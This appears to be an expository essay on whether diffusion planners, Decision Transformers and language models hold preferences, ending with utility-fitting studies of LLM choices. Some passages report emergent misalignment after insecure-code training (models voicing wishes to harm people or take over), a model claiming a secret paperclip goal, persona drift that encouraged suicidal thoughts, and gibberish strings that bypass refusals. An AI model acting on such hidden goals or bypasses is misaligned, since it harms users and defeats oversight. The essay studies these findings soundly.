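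Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply that an agent planning far ahead will leave the room to reduce its uncertainty. This explains why the indifferent agent in the table would open the door once, but after it has looked, the information part is zero, and staying and opening score the same. Yet Sun and Firestone point out that people replay favourite songs and reread poems they know well. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Millidge and colleagues also found that the most natural way to extend free energy into the future discourages exploration, so the information part doesn't follow from avoiding surprise alone.

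Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply differently in *Controlled Optimism*. They see no essential difference between goals and beliefs. Predictions differ in precision, which is the confidence attached to them. A precise prediction of a good outcome resists contrary evidence and drives action. A child who expects to be brilliant at maths may work to make it true, but after enough bad results she revises the expectation, and her goal becomes an ordinary belief.

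Sun and Firestone argue in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that we can't say which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the agent wants. They also give what seems to me the hardest case for the theory that goals are predictions. Someone going out for the evening confidently predicts, from experience, that he will drink too much, so he takes less cash to make the prediction false. A defender could say that he also predicts a sober evening, and that this prediction guides his actions. But then he has two conflicting predictions about the same evening, and he expects one to come true while acting to fulfil the other, which is very close to having a belief and a desire.

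The mathematics distinguishes predictions from preferences, since $q(o\mid\pi)$ and $p_C(o)$ are different distributions. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) criticizes the frequent use of $P(o)$ in the literature for both the outcomes an agent prefers and those that are likely under its model, although the two usually differ. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) gives preferences a separate factor in its formula, and *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) argues against treating desired outcomes as prior knowledge.

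### Planning by filling in the future

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, built a working system on Levine's formula. Their planner, Diffuser, samples trajectories from

$$\tilde{p}(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,h(\tau),$$

where $p$ is a diffusion model of recorded behaviour and $h$ expresses what the user wants. Diffuser treats a trajectory as a grid of numbers, with one column for each moment and rows for both states and actions. If the user wants a high reward, $h$ is the exponential of that reward, and its gradient guides the sampling. If the user wants to reach a place, the program fixes the first and last positions and the model fills in the rest, much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a photograph.

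In the maze experiments, Diffuser was trained on routes between randomly chosen places. Across three mazes, it averaged 119.5 on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert, compared with 47.0 for the next-best method. When the experimenters moved the goal at the start of every episode, the same Diffuser model averaged 129.4 without retraining, while the next-best method fell to 16.9. In a separate test on simulated walking robots, they used Diffuser only to predict the results of actions and a conventional optimiser to plan, and the combination did no better than random. The network's usefulness therefore comes from generating plausible plans as a whole rather than from being an especially good simulator.

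*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the architecture of a language model. The network learns to predict the next action in a recording from the states and actions so far and the "return-to-go", the total reward still to come. The user then enters a desired return, and the network predicts an action consistent with it. The program subtracts the reward received from the desired return, and the cycle repeats. In one demonstration, the training data were random walks on a graph, with a penalty for each step. Given the highest return as its target, the network produced shortest paths, although the data included no demonstrations of how to find them.

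The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 out of 100 on nine tasks with simulated walking robots, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, a leading conventional method. Janner and colleagues list 77.6 for conservative Q-learning on the same nine tasks, so the two methods are probably about equal. Plain imitation of the best recordings often did about as well, which fits the idea that the network learns many levels of skill and the requested return selects one. Nothing in its training marks high returns as good, and a user who requests a low return is asking it to predict bad play.

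### Taking credit for luck

Both systems rely on the assumption that the actions found in successful recordings are good ways to succeed. Suppose a safe action always gains 1, while a gamble is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 6, an average loss of 2.5. Each action appears in half of the recordings.

If the requested return is 1, all of the safe recordings qualify, and so do half of the gambles. A third of the qualifying recordings are therefore gambles, so a network that predicts perfectly will gamble a third of the time.

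| Method | Chance of gambling | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on a return of 1 | 33% | −0.17 |
| Condition on success, with probability $e^r$ | 33% | −0.17 |
| The same, with the coin's odds held fixed | 3% | 0.90 |
| Maximise expected payoff | 0% | 1.00 |

This simplifies an example from *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022). More data can't help, because the network already predicts correctly that people who ended up with 1 gambled a third of the time. The result also depends on how often the people in the recordings gambled. If they gambled 90% of the time, the network would gamble 82% of the time and lose 1.86 on average. If a winning gamble gave 2 and the user asked for 2, the network would gamble every time.

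Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning on a goal reliably achieves it only if achieving it in the recordings is statistically independent of how chance events turned out. They therefore group recordings so that a recording's group gives no information about luck, and replace each recording's return with its group's average. In the example, all gambles would get −2.5 and all safe actions 1, so a request for 1 would always produce the safe action. On a gambling task where the best possible score was 1, the method raised the average score from −0.02 to 1.0. It also improved scores in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent (0.80 to 0.99) and in the puzzle game 2048 (0.57 to 0.81). The problem had not shown up in most earlier benchmarks because chance plays little part in them.

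### Goal-models

In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) proposes that alignment researchers think of an intelligent agent's goals as goal-models. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world-model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He says the idea is not yet fully formed, and suspects that the interesting part is how the many partial models inside an agent reach agreement.

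Ngo mainly contrasts utility functions, which he calls "global but shallow", with goal-models, which he calls "local but deep". A utility function covers every possible world but usually depends on only a few simple features. An architect's goal-model of a great cathedral specifies how thousands of parts fit together, but she may not be able to use it to score a mediocre cathedral or choose between two lotteries over cathedrals. Ngo compares her to a rocket locked on to a target, which keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

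This works best close to the goal. A student who hopes to run a large company has to choose between plans before they have a course to correct. Ngo suggests that such choices may also be a kind of steering, in which people act to maintain an identity such as "I'm successful".

One commenter asked where the identities come from. The reply was that people prefer identities that fit their earlier ones, and that the earliest trace back to whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded. That weakens the proposal as a replacement for reward, although a goal shaped by reward can still work differently from a reward function, as in a tuned image generator. Another commenter objected that the student isn't an example of selection, since he can't try several careers and keep the best.

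The most useful comment suggested treating the Decision Transformer as a toy goal-model. It acts toward a goal without a utility function, and there may be no way to get an estimate of its chance of success from it. But it doesn't represent causality, and its choices depend on implicit predictions of how it will act later. For example, suppose door A leads to certain success if the next move is right, which it was for only 10% of the recorded players who chose A, and door B leads to success half the time whatever the player does. If players chose the doors equally often, a network conditioned on success picks B 83% of the time. But it would always make the right move after A, so it succeeds 58% of the time when it could succeed every time by choosing A.

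A third commenter pointed out that one can sometimes derive a partial ranking of outcomes from a goal-model, at least within a limited domain. This seems the right way to relate goal-models to utility functions. A utility function fitted to the architect's choices might predict her decisions about nearly finished cathedrals but be useless for anything far from her plan.

### When a distribution is a goal

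A forecast and a plan can consist of exactly the same numbers. Diffuser's grid for a car could be a traffic analyst's prediction or a set of steering commands. The two differ in what should happen when the car deviates from the grid, for example by skidding. The analyst should revise the forecast, while the controller should steer back toward the destination.

Diffuser's formula makes this division explicit. A new wall in the maze is a reason to change $p(\tau)$, the model of what can happen, but not $h(\tau)$, which represents where the user wants to go. The gambling failure comes from missing a related distinction, between what the agent controls and what it doesn't. Conditioning on success changes the coin's odds along with the action, as if the agent controlled both.

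A plain image generator has only the equivalent of $p$. Saying that it predicts its own images and then makes the prediction true is as empty as explaining charity by a prediction of good deeds, and the same could be said of a loaded die. No single image can fall short of the generator's distribution, and the generator has no means of correcting an image. Filling in part of a photograph uses the same operation as filling in a route, but no motor acts on the completed photograph.

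A robot painter could turn the same network's output into a goal. Suppose the robot takes one sample from the generator, photographs its canvas after every stroke, and keeps painting until the canvas matches the sample. It would repaint any area that someone smudged. If someone swapped the red and blue paints, it would see the wrong colour and correct it, provided it could try another pot. The sample is then a goal of the whole robot. This goal is local but deep, since it specifies every detail of one painting but gives little basis for ranking others.

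## What the preference would belong to: the network, the character or the system

The robot painter's goal belonged to the whole robot and not to the image network inside it. Language models need a similar separation, because their output often portrays people who want things. Suppose someone gives a language model the opening of a crime novel, and it writes a kidnapper's note: "Pay by midnight, or you won't see your brother again." The note expresses a preference for money, and there are four things that might hold it:

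- The training process changed the network's weights so that it would predict text better.
- The network turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token.
- The character, here the kidnapper, is someone the text portrays.
- The deployed system is the network together with the sampling program, the prompt and any tools or memory. If it has an email account, the note could reach a real person.

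In the comments on *FAQ* (2023), a set of questions and answers about AI systems without goals of their own, the forum author porby recommends specifying what is and isn't part of the agent under discussion. For example, we can describe a training process as preferring some networks to others even if the network it produces has no preferences about the world.

### The training signal

In December 2022, the same month as the exchange about Stable Diffusion, the same community debated the question *Does a LLM have a utility function?*, where LLM stands for large language model. One participant said that it obviously does, because the model wants the most likely next token and the training code states this explicitly. Others replied that the code contains only a training signal, which stops affecting the network once developers fix the weights.

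The claim also leaves out sampling. If "midnight" follows "Pay by" 60% of the time in novels like this one and "dawn" follows it 40% of the time, an ordinary sampler writes "dawn" in 40% of its attempts.

A more careful answer in the thread was to ask whether a utility function gives a shorter description of the model's decisions. Another participant cited an essay from earlier that year, which gave four reasons why it doesn't for a network trained only to predict text:

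- The people in the training text rarely act optimally for their goals. A kidnapper may make a careless mistake, and the network has to predict the mistake.
- The training text records incompatible goals. A crime novel contains a kidnapper who wants the ransom and a detective who wants to stop him, and the network has to predict both.
- Many predictions match no agent's action. The year in a newspaper's dateline is just a fact about when the paper came out.
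- When the text leaves the next word open, training favours spreading probability over the options, whereas a maximiser would commit to the best one.

The argument that the network is not a maximiser because it spreads its probability over several words is weaker than the others. A forecaster scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next does best by matching the true probabilities, such as 60% for one word and 40% for another. A maximiser can therefore spread its probability if it maximises the quality of its forecasts. This leaves open whether the network has a preference for predicting well.

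### Simulators and role play

The essay itself proposed calling such networks simulators, and compared them to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and a student who fails it, but we attribute the answers to the students rather than to the laws. Similarly, the network is the rule by which a text continues, and the kidnapper is one of the things that can appear in a text that follows this rule.

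Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop this view for chatbots, mainly those built on a base model. They hold that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". A character can appear to have them, to the extent that the text portrays them convincingly. When a user provokes a chatbot into making threats, this shows that the network can portray disagreeable characters, not that it has a hidden agenda.

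The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor usually studies a part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that "thinks of" an object may not have chosen one. It can produce answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, if a detective asks the kidnapper where the brother is, the answer may be a cellar on one attempt and a boat on the next.

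We can therefore test a preference attributed to a character by regenerating the continuation many times. If the kidnapper demands money in nearly every continuation, the text so far determines what he wants. If he sometimes wants revenge instead, his motive is still undetermined, and the network doesn't store any further fact about what he really wants.

Critics of the word "simulator" object that a network has to do arithmetic to predict the answer to a difficult sum, and that imitating the person who wrote the sum may not help. Defenders reply that they meant only that repeated sampling makes the text unfold according to a learned rule, not that the network contains a detailed model of the writer. On either reading, the network is distinct from the characters it writes, such as the kidnapper.

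### Does the network want to predict well?

Someone might still say that the network is an agent that cares only about playing its roles accurately. This view can be tested, because an agent that wanted its predictions to succeed would try to make its task easier, for example by steering a novel it was writing toward clichés. It might also try to prevent its own shutdown, which would end its predictions.

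porby's *FAQ* explains why ordinary training works against this. In training, the rest of the document already exists, and nothing the network predicts can change it. Suppose "midnight" leads to a more predictable story than "dawn", and the network raises its probability from 60% to 90%. Its average loss on that word rises from 0.67 to 0.98 nats, and it gains nothing later because the actual story stays the same. (The network can store the results of its calculations on one word to help with later words, and training encourages this. But it affects the network's calculations, not the events in the story.) If developers instead rewarded a network for the number of correct predictions over a text that it helped to write, steering toward clichés could pay.

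porby calls the tendency to take steps for the sake of a later goal instrumentality. The kidnapper shows a lot of it. He rents a van and disguises his voice, though he values neither for its own sake. Reinforcement learning on a long game requires instrumentality too, since a player may need thousands of moves before earning any reward. A pure predictor gets a score for each output straight away, so training gives it little reason to output one thing in order to achieve another.

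*Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, by porby, describes the utility function a pure predictor would have if we insisted on giving it one. It is broad because it covers every kind of text, and dense because it evaluates every output directly, which leaves little room for other aims to develop. It is shallow because the output itself satisfies it. Once the network has assigned "dawn" a probability of 40%, nothing that happens afterwards, including whether the kidnapper gets his money, could satisfy the function any further.

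A commenter objected that calling this a "utility" is confusing, since utilities normally concern outcomes in the world. porby replied that an agent's own behaviour is part of the world, so an agent can have preferences about it. That is true, but attributing a utility to the network in this sense is nearly uninformative. A function that gives a high value to whatever output the network produces for each input is almost the same as the one in the triviality argument, and porby concedes in the *FAQ* that such a function could describe any agent. The informative part of the proposal is therefore its claim that the best description of a pure predictor doesn't include preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input.

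### Conditional preferences

porby calls a system with this property goal agnostic, and adds a second requirement, that a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction.

The *FAQ* uses board games to explain why prediction would produce such a system. Suppose a network learns to predict one player of chess and one of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If the antichess player's aims influence a prediction about ordinary chess, the prediction gets worse, and training reduces that influence. Each player's aims end up affecting only the predictions about that player's game. As the training data expands to include more players, and then novels, computer programs and scientific data, fewer and fewer aims could be common to everything the network predicts.

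This is a good argument about aims that would show up in the training data, but it is less conclusive about a hidden planner inside the network that predicts well during training and does something else later. porby considers such a planner possible but unlikely, because training would have to reach it through a series of small changes, and an early version that couldn't yet hide its aims would predict worse.

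Becoming coherent need not give a predictor goals about the world either. Suppose the kidnapper prefers diamonds to cash, cash to a painting, and the painting to diamonds. No utility function over ransoms fits him. But a network that portrays him accurately can still satisfy the axioms, because its own utility function concerns only which text should follow which. In *One path to coherence* (2023), porby suggests that an agent with circular preferences could likewise become coherent by valuing "diamonds when the alternative is cash" instead of diamonds. porby calls this conditionalisation and expects it to be the easiest way for a predictor to become coherent, since nearly all of its preferences are already conditional.

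After conditionalisation, the agent would still lose money on each trade around the circle, a loss the axioms don't account for. In a population of competing agents, those that became coherent about resources would tend to keep more resources and spread. porby accepts that such external selection could favour goal-directed systems even if nothing inside a predictor favours them.

### When the character can act

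A lack of goals in the network doesn't make a system safe. In an example from porby, a machine does nothing when its switch is in one position and pursues the worst outcomes it can when the switch is in the other. The machine as a whole has no preference that holds in both positions, but it is still dangerous in the second. A language model is like a machine whose switch has an astronomical number of positions, set by the prompt, and very few of them are that dangerous.

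However, people choose prompts deliberately, and someone who wants a skilled blackmailer will look for the prompt that produces one. In the comments, porby estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75% to 80% of that risk to misuse, including accidental misuse.

Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot's role play has real effects if it can send email or use a bank account. A user who has sent money to a real account is no better off if the system was only playing a part. A commenter on porby's account of shallow utilities described a similar problem on a larger scale. An AI that can imitate a conversation could imitate a committee of ten clever people talking a thousand times faster than humans do. If its operators let the committee use the internet and work on improving its own AI, they could turn a predictor into a powerful optimiser. porby agreed that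 a predictor without goals is at best a foundation for safety.

The kidnapper's note shows how the preference can pass from the character to the system. In a novel, the threat has no consequences outside the story. Now suppose a program runs the same network in a loop, with a prompt that describes the kidnapper, an email account and a way to check whether payment has arrived. The system sends the threat, looks for another address if the first is wrong, and writes again if no money comes. It changes its actions when their consequences change, which the network does not do by itself, since it only produces probabilities for the next word. Saying that the system wants the ransom now helps predict what it will do outside the story.

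Replacing the kidnapper with a detective in the prompt would give the system a different aim without changing the network, much as changing the reward changes the aim of a guided image sampler. If a memory carried the kidnapper's plans into later sessions, the aim could also outlast the conversation, still without any change to the network.

Another commenter on the *FAQ* pointed out that a lack of goals is also risky. A very capable system without goals might cause irreversible damage because it had no reason to check the consequences of its actions carefully. A system with strong preferences about the future would at least try to avoid accidents that would thwart those preferences.

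### One stable character

Few people use a pure predictor. Companies train chatbots further to portray a helpful AI assistant. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledged that this training might blur the distinction between the simulator and its characters. porby suspects that it can make the assistant's values part of the network's ordinary behaviour, even when the prompt doesn't include them.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a network learns to portray many characters during its initial training on text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They distinguish the Assistant from both the network and the deployed product, and think it reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel.

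On this account, a villain in a chatbot's story is a character written by another character, the Assistant. The Assistant writes a kidnapper's note when asked for a crime story, but it may refuse to send the same note to a neighbour. The kidnapper wants the ransom in both cases, so the refusal is evidence about the Assistant's preferences.

The best evidence for the account comes from surprising effects of training. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code, some of the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that a character who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too. Their explanation is supported by the fact that the broader misbehaviour doesn't appear when the user's requests in training explicitly ask for insecure code, so that the same code no longer suggests malice.

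Researchers have also looked inside such a model, a version of GPT-4o, and found a pattern of activity that they could strengthen or weaken to strongly increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The pattern also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The network seems to use some of the same machinery for a fictional kidnapper as for a malicious assistant. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies patterns that control other character traits. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether habits carry over from fiction to the chatbot. The experimenters trained a model only on third-person stories about human characters. If the friendly, helpful characters had an odd habit, such as talking about crows in response to a trigger, the Assistant picked it up.

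In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped these characters more systematically. They asked three openly available models to play 275 roles, collected 1,200 answers for each, and averaged the network's activations over the answers that stayed in role. The direction along which these averages varied most ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers. The models' default character lay almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but far from either end of the next nine directions.

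For one model, Lu and colleagues also tested the version from before assistant training, and its main directions were nearly identical to the tuned model's. But that version was processing answers written by the tuned model, so the result shows that it already represented differences between characters, not that it would have behaved like the Assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers could detect emotion in the activations of base models as well as tuned ones. This supports the claim that later training reuses existing representations, but it has a similar limit, because a network can represent the kidnapper's anger without having a preference of its own.

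Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to their default character, the Assistant. When they pushed the activations away from the Assistant, the models more readily took on other identities. Models also drifted away from the Assistant without being pushed, in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own workings. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range along this direction reduced the harmful behaviour.

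A character can be stable in some respects and still have odd values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A persona's behaviour may vary with the situation, as when someone writes formally at work and casually to friends, but its values must be consistent. If developers assemble an assistant from fragments of many speakers, it may have a patchwork of values, including some they never intended.

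Even an explicit statement of a goal may belong to a character the model is briefly playing. Experimenters wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal. Making paperclips is the standard example of a dangerous AI's goal, so a writer might choose it for an AI with a secret.

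### Something behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour. In one picture they describe, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In the opposing picture, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that uses the Assistant as a mask while pursuing its own aims.

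Some behaviour fits no human character well. One model, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Certain strings of near-gibberish can also make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest that these are failed attempts by the network to portray the Assistant, much as a writer who doesn't know a boiling point might have a character state the wrong one. This is plausible for arithmetic, but if every strange action counts as a failed portrayal, no behaviour could be evidence against the account. Its defenders therefore need to say in advance which failures they expect.

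porby's argument gives some reason to prefer the operating system for a network that has only learned to predict text. It gives much less for one that developers have also trained to complete long tasks, because the reward then depends on what a whole series of actions achieves. Such training can favour instrumental steps, and it could attach them to the Assistant, to a more limited habit or to something that no character in the text expresses. Knowing that a model began as a predictor doesn't tell us which.

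### What a plain image generator can offer

Stable Diffusion without guidance has fewer candidates for what might hold a preference. Its training process favoured weights that removed noise accurately, but that process ended before anyone used the model. As with a text predictor, training did not reward the network for making one step worse to improve a later one, because it scored the output at each noise level separately.

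The generator can make a picture of the kidnapper holding his note, and viewers will infer that he wants money. But a single picture has no later moment in which he could send another note or accept a different ransom, so knowing his preference doesn't help predict what else the generator will do. A guided sampler or the robot painter can have a preference as a whole system, for as long as its reward or target stays in place.

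## Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

A language model's choices are easier to study than those of a character in a finished picture, because an experimenter can offer the model thousands of pairs of outcomes and record which one it picks. The experimenter fixes the outcomes in advance, so the choices may not fit any utility function over them.

### From answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the letter as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1. They also swapped the two options and pooled the answers, because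 many models favour one letter. The share of answers for an outcome estimates the probability that the model picks it over the other.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome's utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve every time someone asks. Outcome $x$ has its own mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and the option with the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve. Its mean $m$ is the difference between the two means, and its variance $v$ is the sum of the two variances, so the model picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

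$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $z$.

Suppose the fit gives ten dollars a mean utility of 0, a kayak 0.5 and the fall in poverty 2, with standard deviations of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. The language model should then choose the kayak over ten dollars in 69% of answers, the fall in poverty over the kayak in 93%, and the fall in poverty over ten dollars in 99%.

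In this model, the outcome with the higher mean always has a better than even chance of being chosen, so the fitted utilities rank outcomes without cycles whatever the language model answered. As with reward models, that consistency comes from the method. The evidence is how well the utilities predict answers that were not used in the fit. These predictions could easily fail, because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs and the fit has only about 1,000 adjustable numbers.

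Later work varies the procedure. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) holds out 5% of the pairs for testing. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) gives every outcome the same variance and fits only the means. Mazeika and colleagues save money by asking mostly about pairs whose fitted means are close, whereas *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asks about all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios.

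### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 chat models and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a broad exam they used to measure capability. More capable models gave more decisive answers and produced fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. A model answering at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, but the rate was below 1% for the largest models.

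A ranking without cycles is not enough to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns choices between lotteries. The experimenters therefore also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each one directly. The gap between this utility and the average utility of the prizes shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank when the models had to work out the odds themselves. In one such case, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to an average over the individual candidates.

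The lottery results are more informative than the low rate of cycles, because a Thurstonian model sets the scale of utility by how consistently the language model gives the same answer. The fit doesn't require that scale to match the language model's choices under risk.

Another experiment used 20 small scenarios in which one state makes another more or less likely. For example, working hard makes promotion more likely. In more capable models, the utility of the earlier state was closer to the utility expected from its likely results. The fit became much worse when the experimenters substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, which shows that the method doesn't produce a good fit with any set of probabilities whatsoever.

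Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. One reason for caution is that many of the 500 outcomes differ greatly in desirability. Almost anyone would choose a kayak over an asteroid impact, and a model can answer such questions consistently with only a rough idea of what people like. Choices between similarly desirable outcomes are a harder test, as is presenting the same choice in different ways. Consistent choices also don't establish whether the fitted utilities affect anything else the model does.

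### Softmax is already a random utility model

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the last step of text generation has exactly the form of a random utility model. Give each token $i$ the utility

$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $u_i$ is its logit, $\tau$ is the temperature and each $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, for which $P(\varepsilon < z) = \exp(-e^{-z})$. Picking the token with the highest $U_i$ then gives exactly the softmax probabilities.

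They prove this with an integral, but we can also see it by imagining a race between random events. If $\varepsilon_i$ has a Gumbel distribution, $e^{-\varepsilon_i}$ has an exponential distribution, the usual model of the wait for an event that occurs at a constant average rate. The token with the highest $U_i$ has the smallest $e^{-U_i/\tau}$, which equals $e^{-u_i/\tau}\,e^{-\varepsilon_i}$. This quantity is distributed like the wait for an event with rate $e^{u_i/\tau}$. When several such events race, each comes first with a probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the rates are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

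The proof works for any logits, including those of a network with random weights or one that answers "A" to every question. We therefore learn nothing about a particular model from the fact that it has such a utility function, which is the triviality argument again. Even transitivity is automatic within a single prompt, because the logits are numbers and ranking options by number can't produce a cycle.

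The utilities also apply to the letters A and B as they appear in one prompt. We can attribute a preference about the things the letters stand for only if those things keep the same utilities when the prompt changes. Buchanan and Foster accept this and test whether this happens by comparing answers across prompts.

### Twelve models choose investments

Each of their prompts describes two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model chooses one by replying with a single letter. They tested seven models whose logits they could read and five private ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whose choices they mostly had to sample. They corrected for the order of the options in every test below except the one with identical portfolios. A score of 1 is perfect.

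| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Ranks the third pair as the first two imply | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Identical portfolios | Picks A and B equally often | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Irrelevant alternative | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

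Only Claude 4.5 Haiku scored below 0.95 on transitivity. The models also passed a test of continuity, in which one portfolio starts out worse than another and gradually becomes better, and the model's preference should switch at some point.

The models did poorly on the other two tests. When both options were the same portfolio, several models chose the same letter almost every time. On the last test, a score of 0.5 means that adding the third portfolio changed the odds between the first two by a factor of three. Gemma 4 had the lowest score, which corresponds to a factor of about 15. Under softmax, the odds between two tokens depend only on their own logits, but adding an option changes the prompt, so the network computes new logits for A and B.

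Buchanan and Foster also fitted a specific utility function, $V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive $\beta$ indicates risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive $\beta$, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011.

We can use the published estimates to predict how each model would choose between two portfolios. If one has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%, then with the effect of order removed, Qwen 3 (8B) should choose the riskier one about 73% of the time and Ministral 3 about 33%.

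However, the estimates depend on wording. With the same facts in a terser prompt, Ministral's $\beta$ fell from 0.011 to 0.004, and the predicted share for the riskier portfolio rose to 55%. For Llama 3.1 (8B), $\beta$ fell from 0.009 to nearly zero. Gemma 4's estimate barely moved, so a stable attitude to risk is possible, but testing one prompt isn't enough to establish it.

To check the method against a known answer, Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow this utility function with $\beta$ set to 0.0001 and 0.0045, and recovered values of 0.00009 and 0.0046 on new pairs of portfolios. The training also penalised favouring a letter, and both copies scored about 0.99 with identical portfolios, up from 0.84. On the irrelevant-alternative test, they scored 0.95 and 0.80, compared with 0.92 before training.

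### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues had already argued that order effects need not undermine a model's preferences. In their example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" whichever option came first. It took $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both. They suggest that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always answering "A" (or, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "B"). Pooling the two orders turns such answers into an even split, which made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices for a wide range of models.

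The portfolio results largely support them. For the seven models with readable logits, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model chose the same letter after the options swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened 14% of the time when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios had equal fitted utility. The very low score with identical portfolios is less damaging than it looks, because a chooser that answers "A" whenever it is indifferent would also get a very low score.

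But someone who is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take $3,100 over the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" at $3,100 and at $5,000, whichever option came first, it would have no ranking of the two options, which violates completeness. Pooling the two orders gives an even split in either case, so it can't distinguish indifference from a missing preference. The defence also doesn't explain why a worse third portfolio changes the odds between the other two.

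When Buchanan and Foster asked four of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the effect of position grew in all four, though in one it switched to favouring the second option. It also grew relative to the effect of the portfolios' returns.

### Improving one option at a time

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) use this principle to test the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues reported. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-rung ladder from worst to best. A ladder about a recession, for example, could run from a deep recession to a mild one. One hundred ladders remained after human review and a check of the ordering by GPT-5.5.

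The experimenters compared every rung with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, half in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often each of the seven rungs of one ladder beat one statement. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next. The table gives the share of curves that passed for the models tested both with and without reasoning.

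| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, and helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most. Size didn't have a consistent effect. The mini version did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, and Llama 3.1 (8B), a small, much older model, reached 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with capability. They conjecture that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one.

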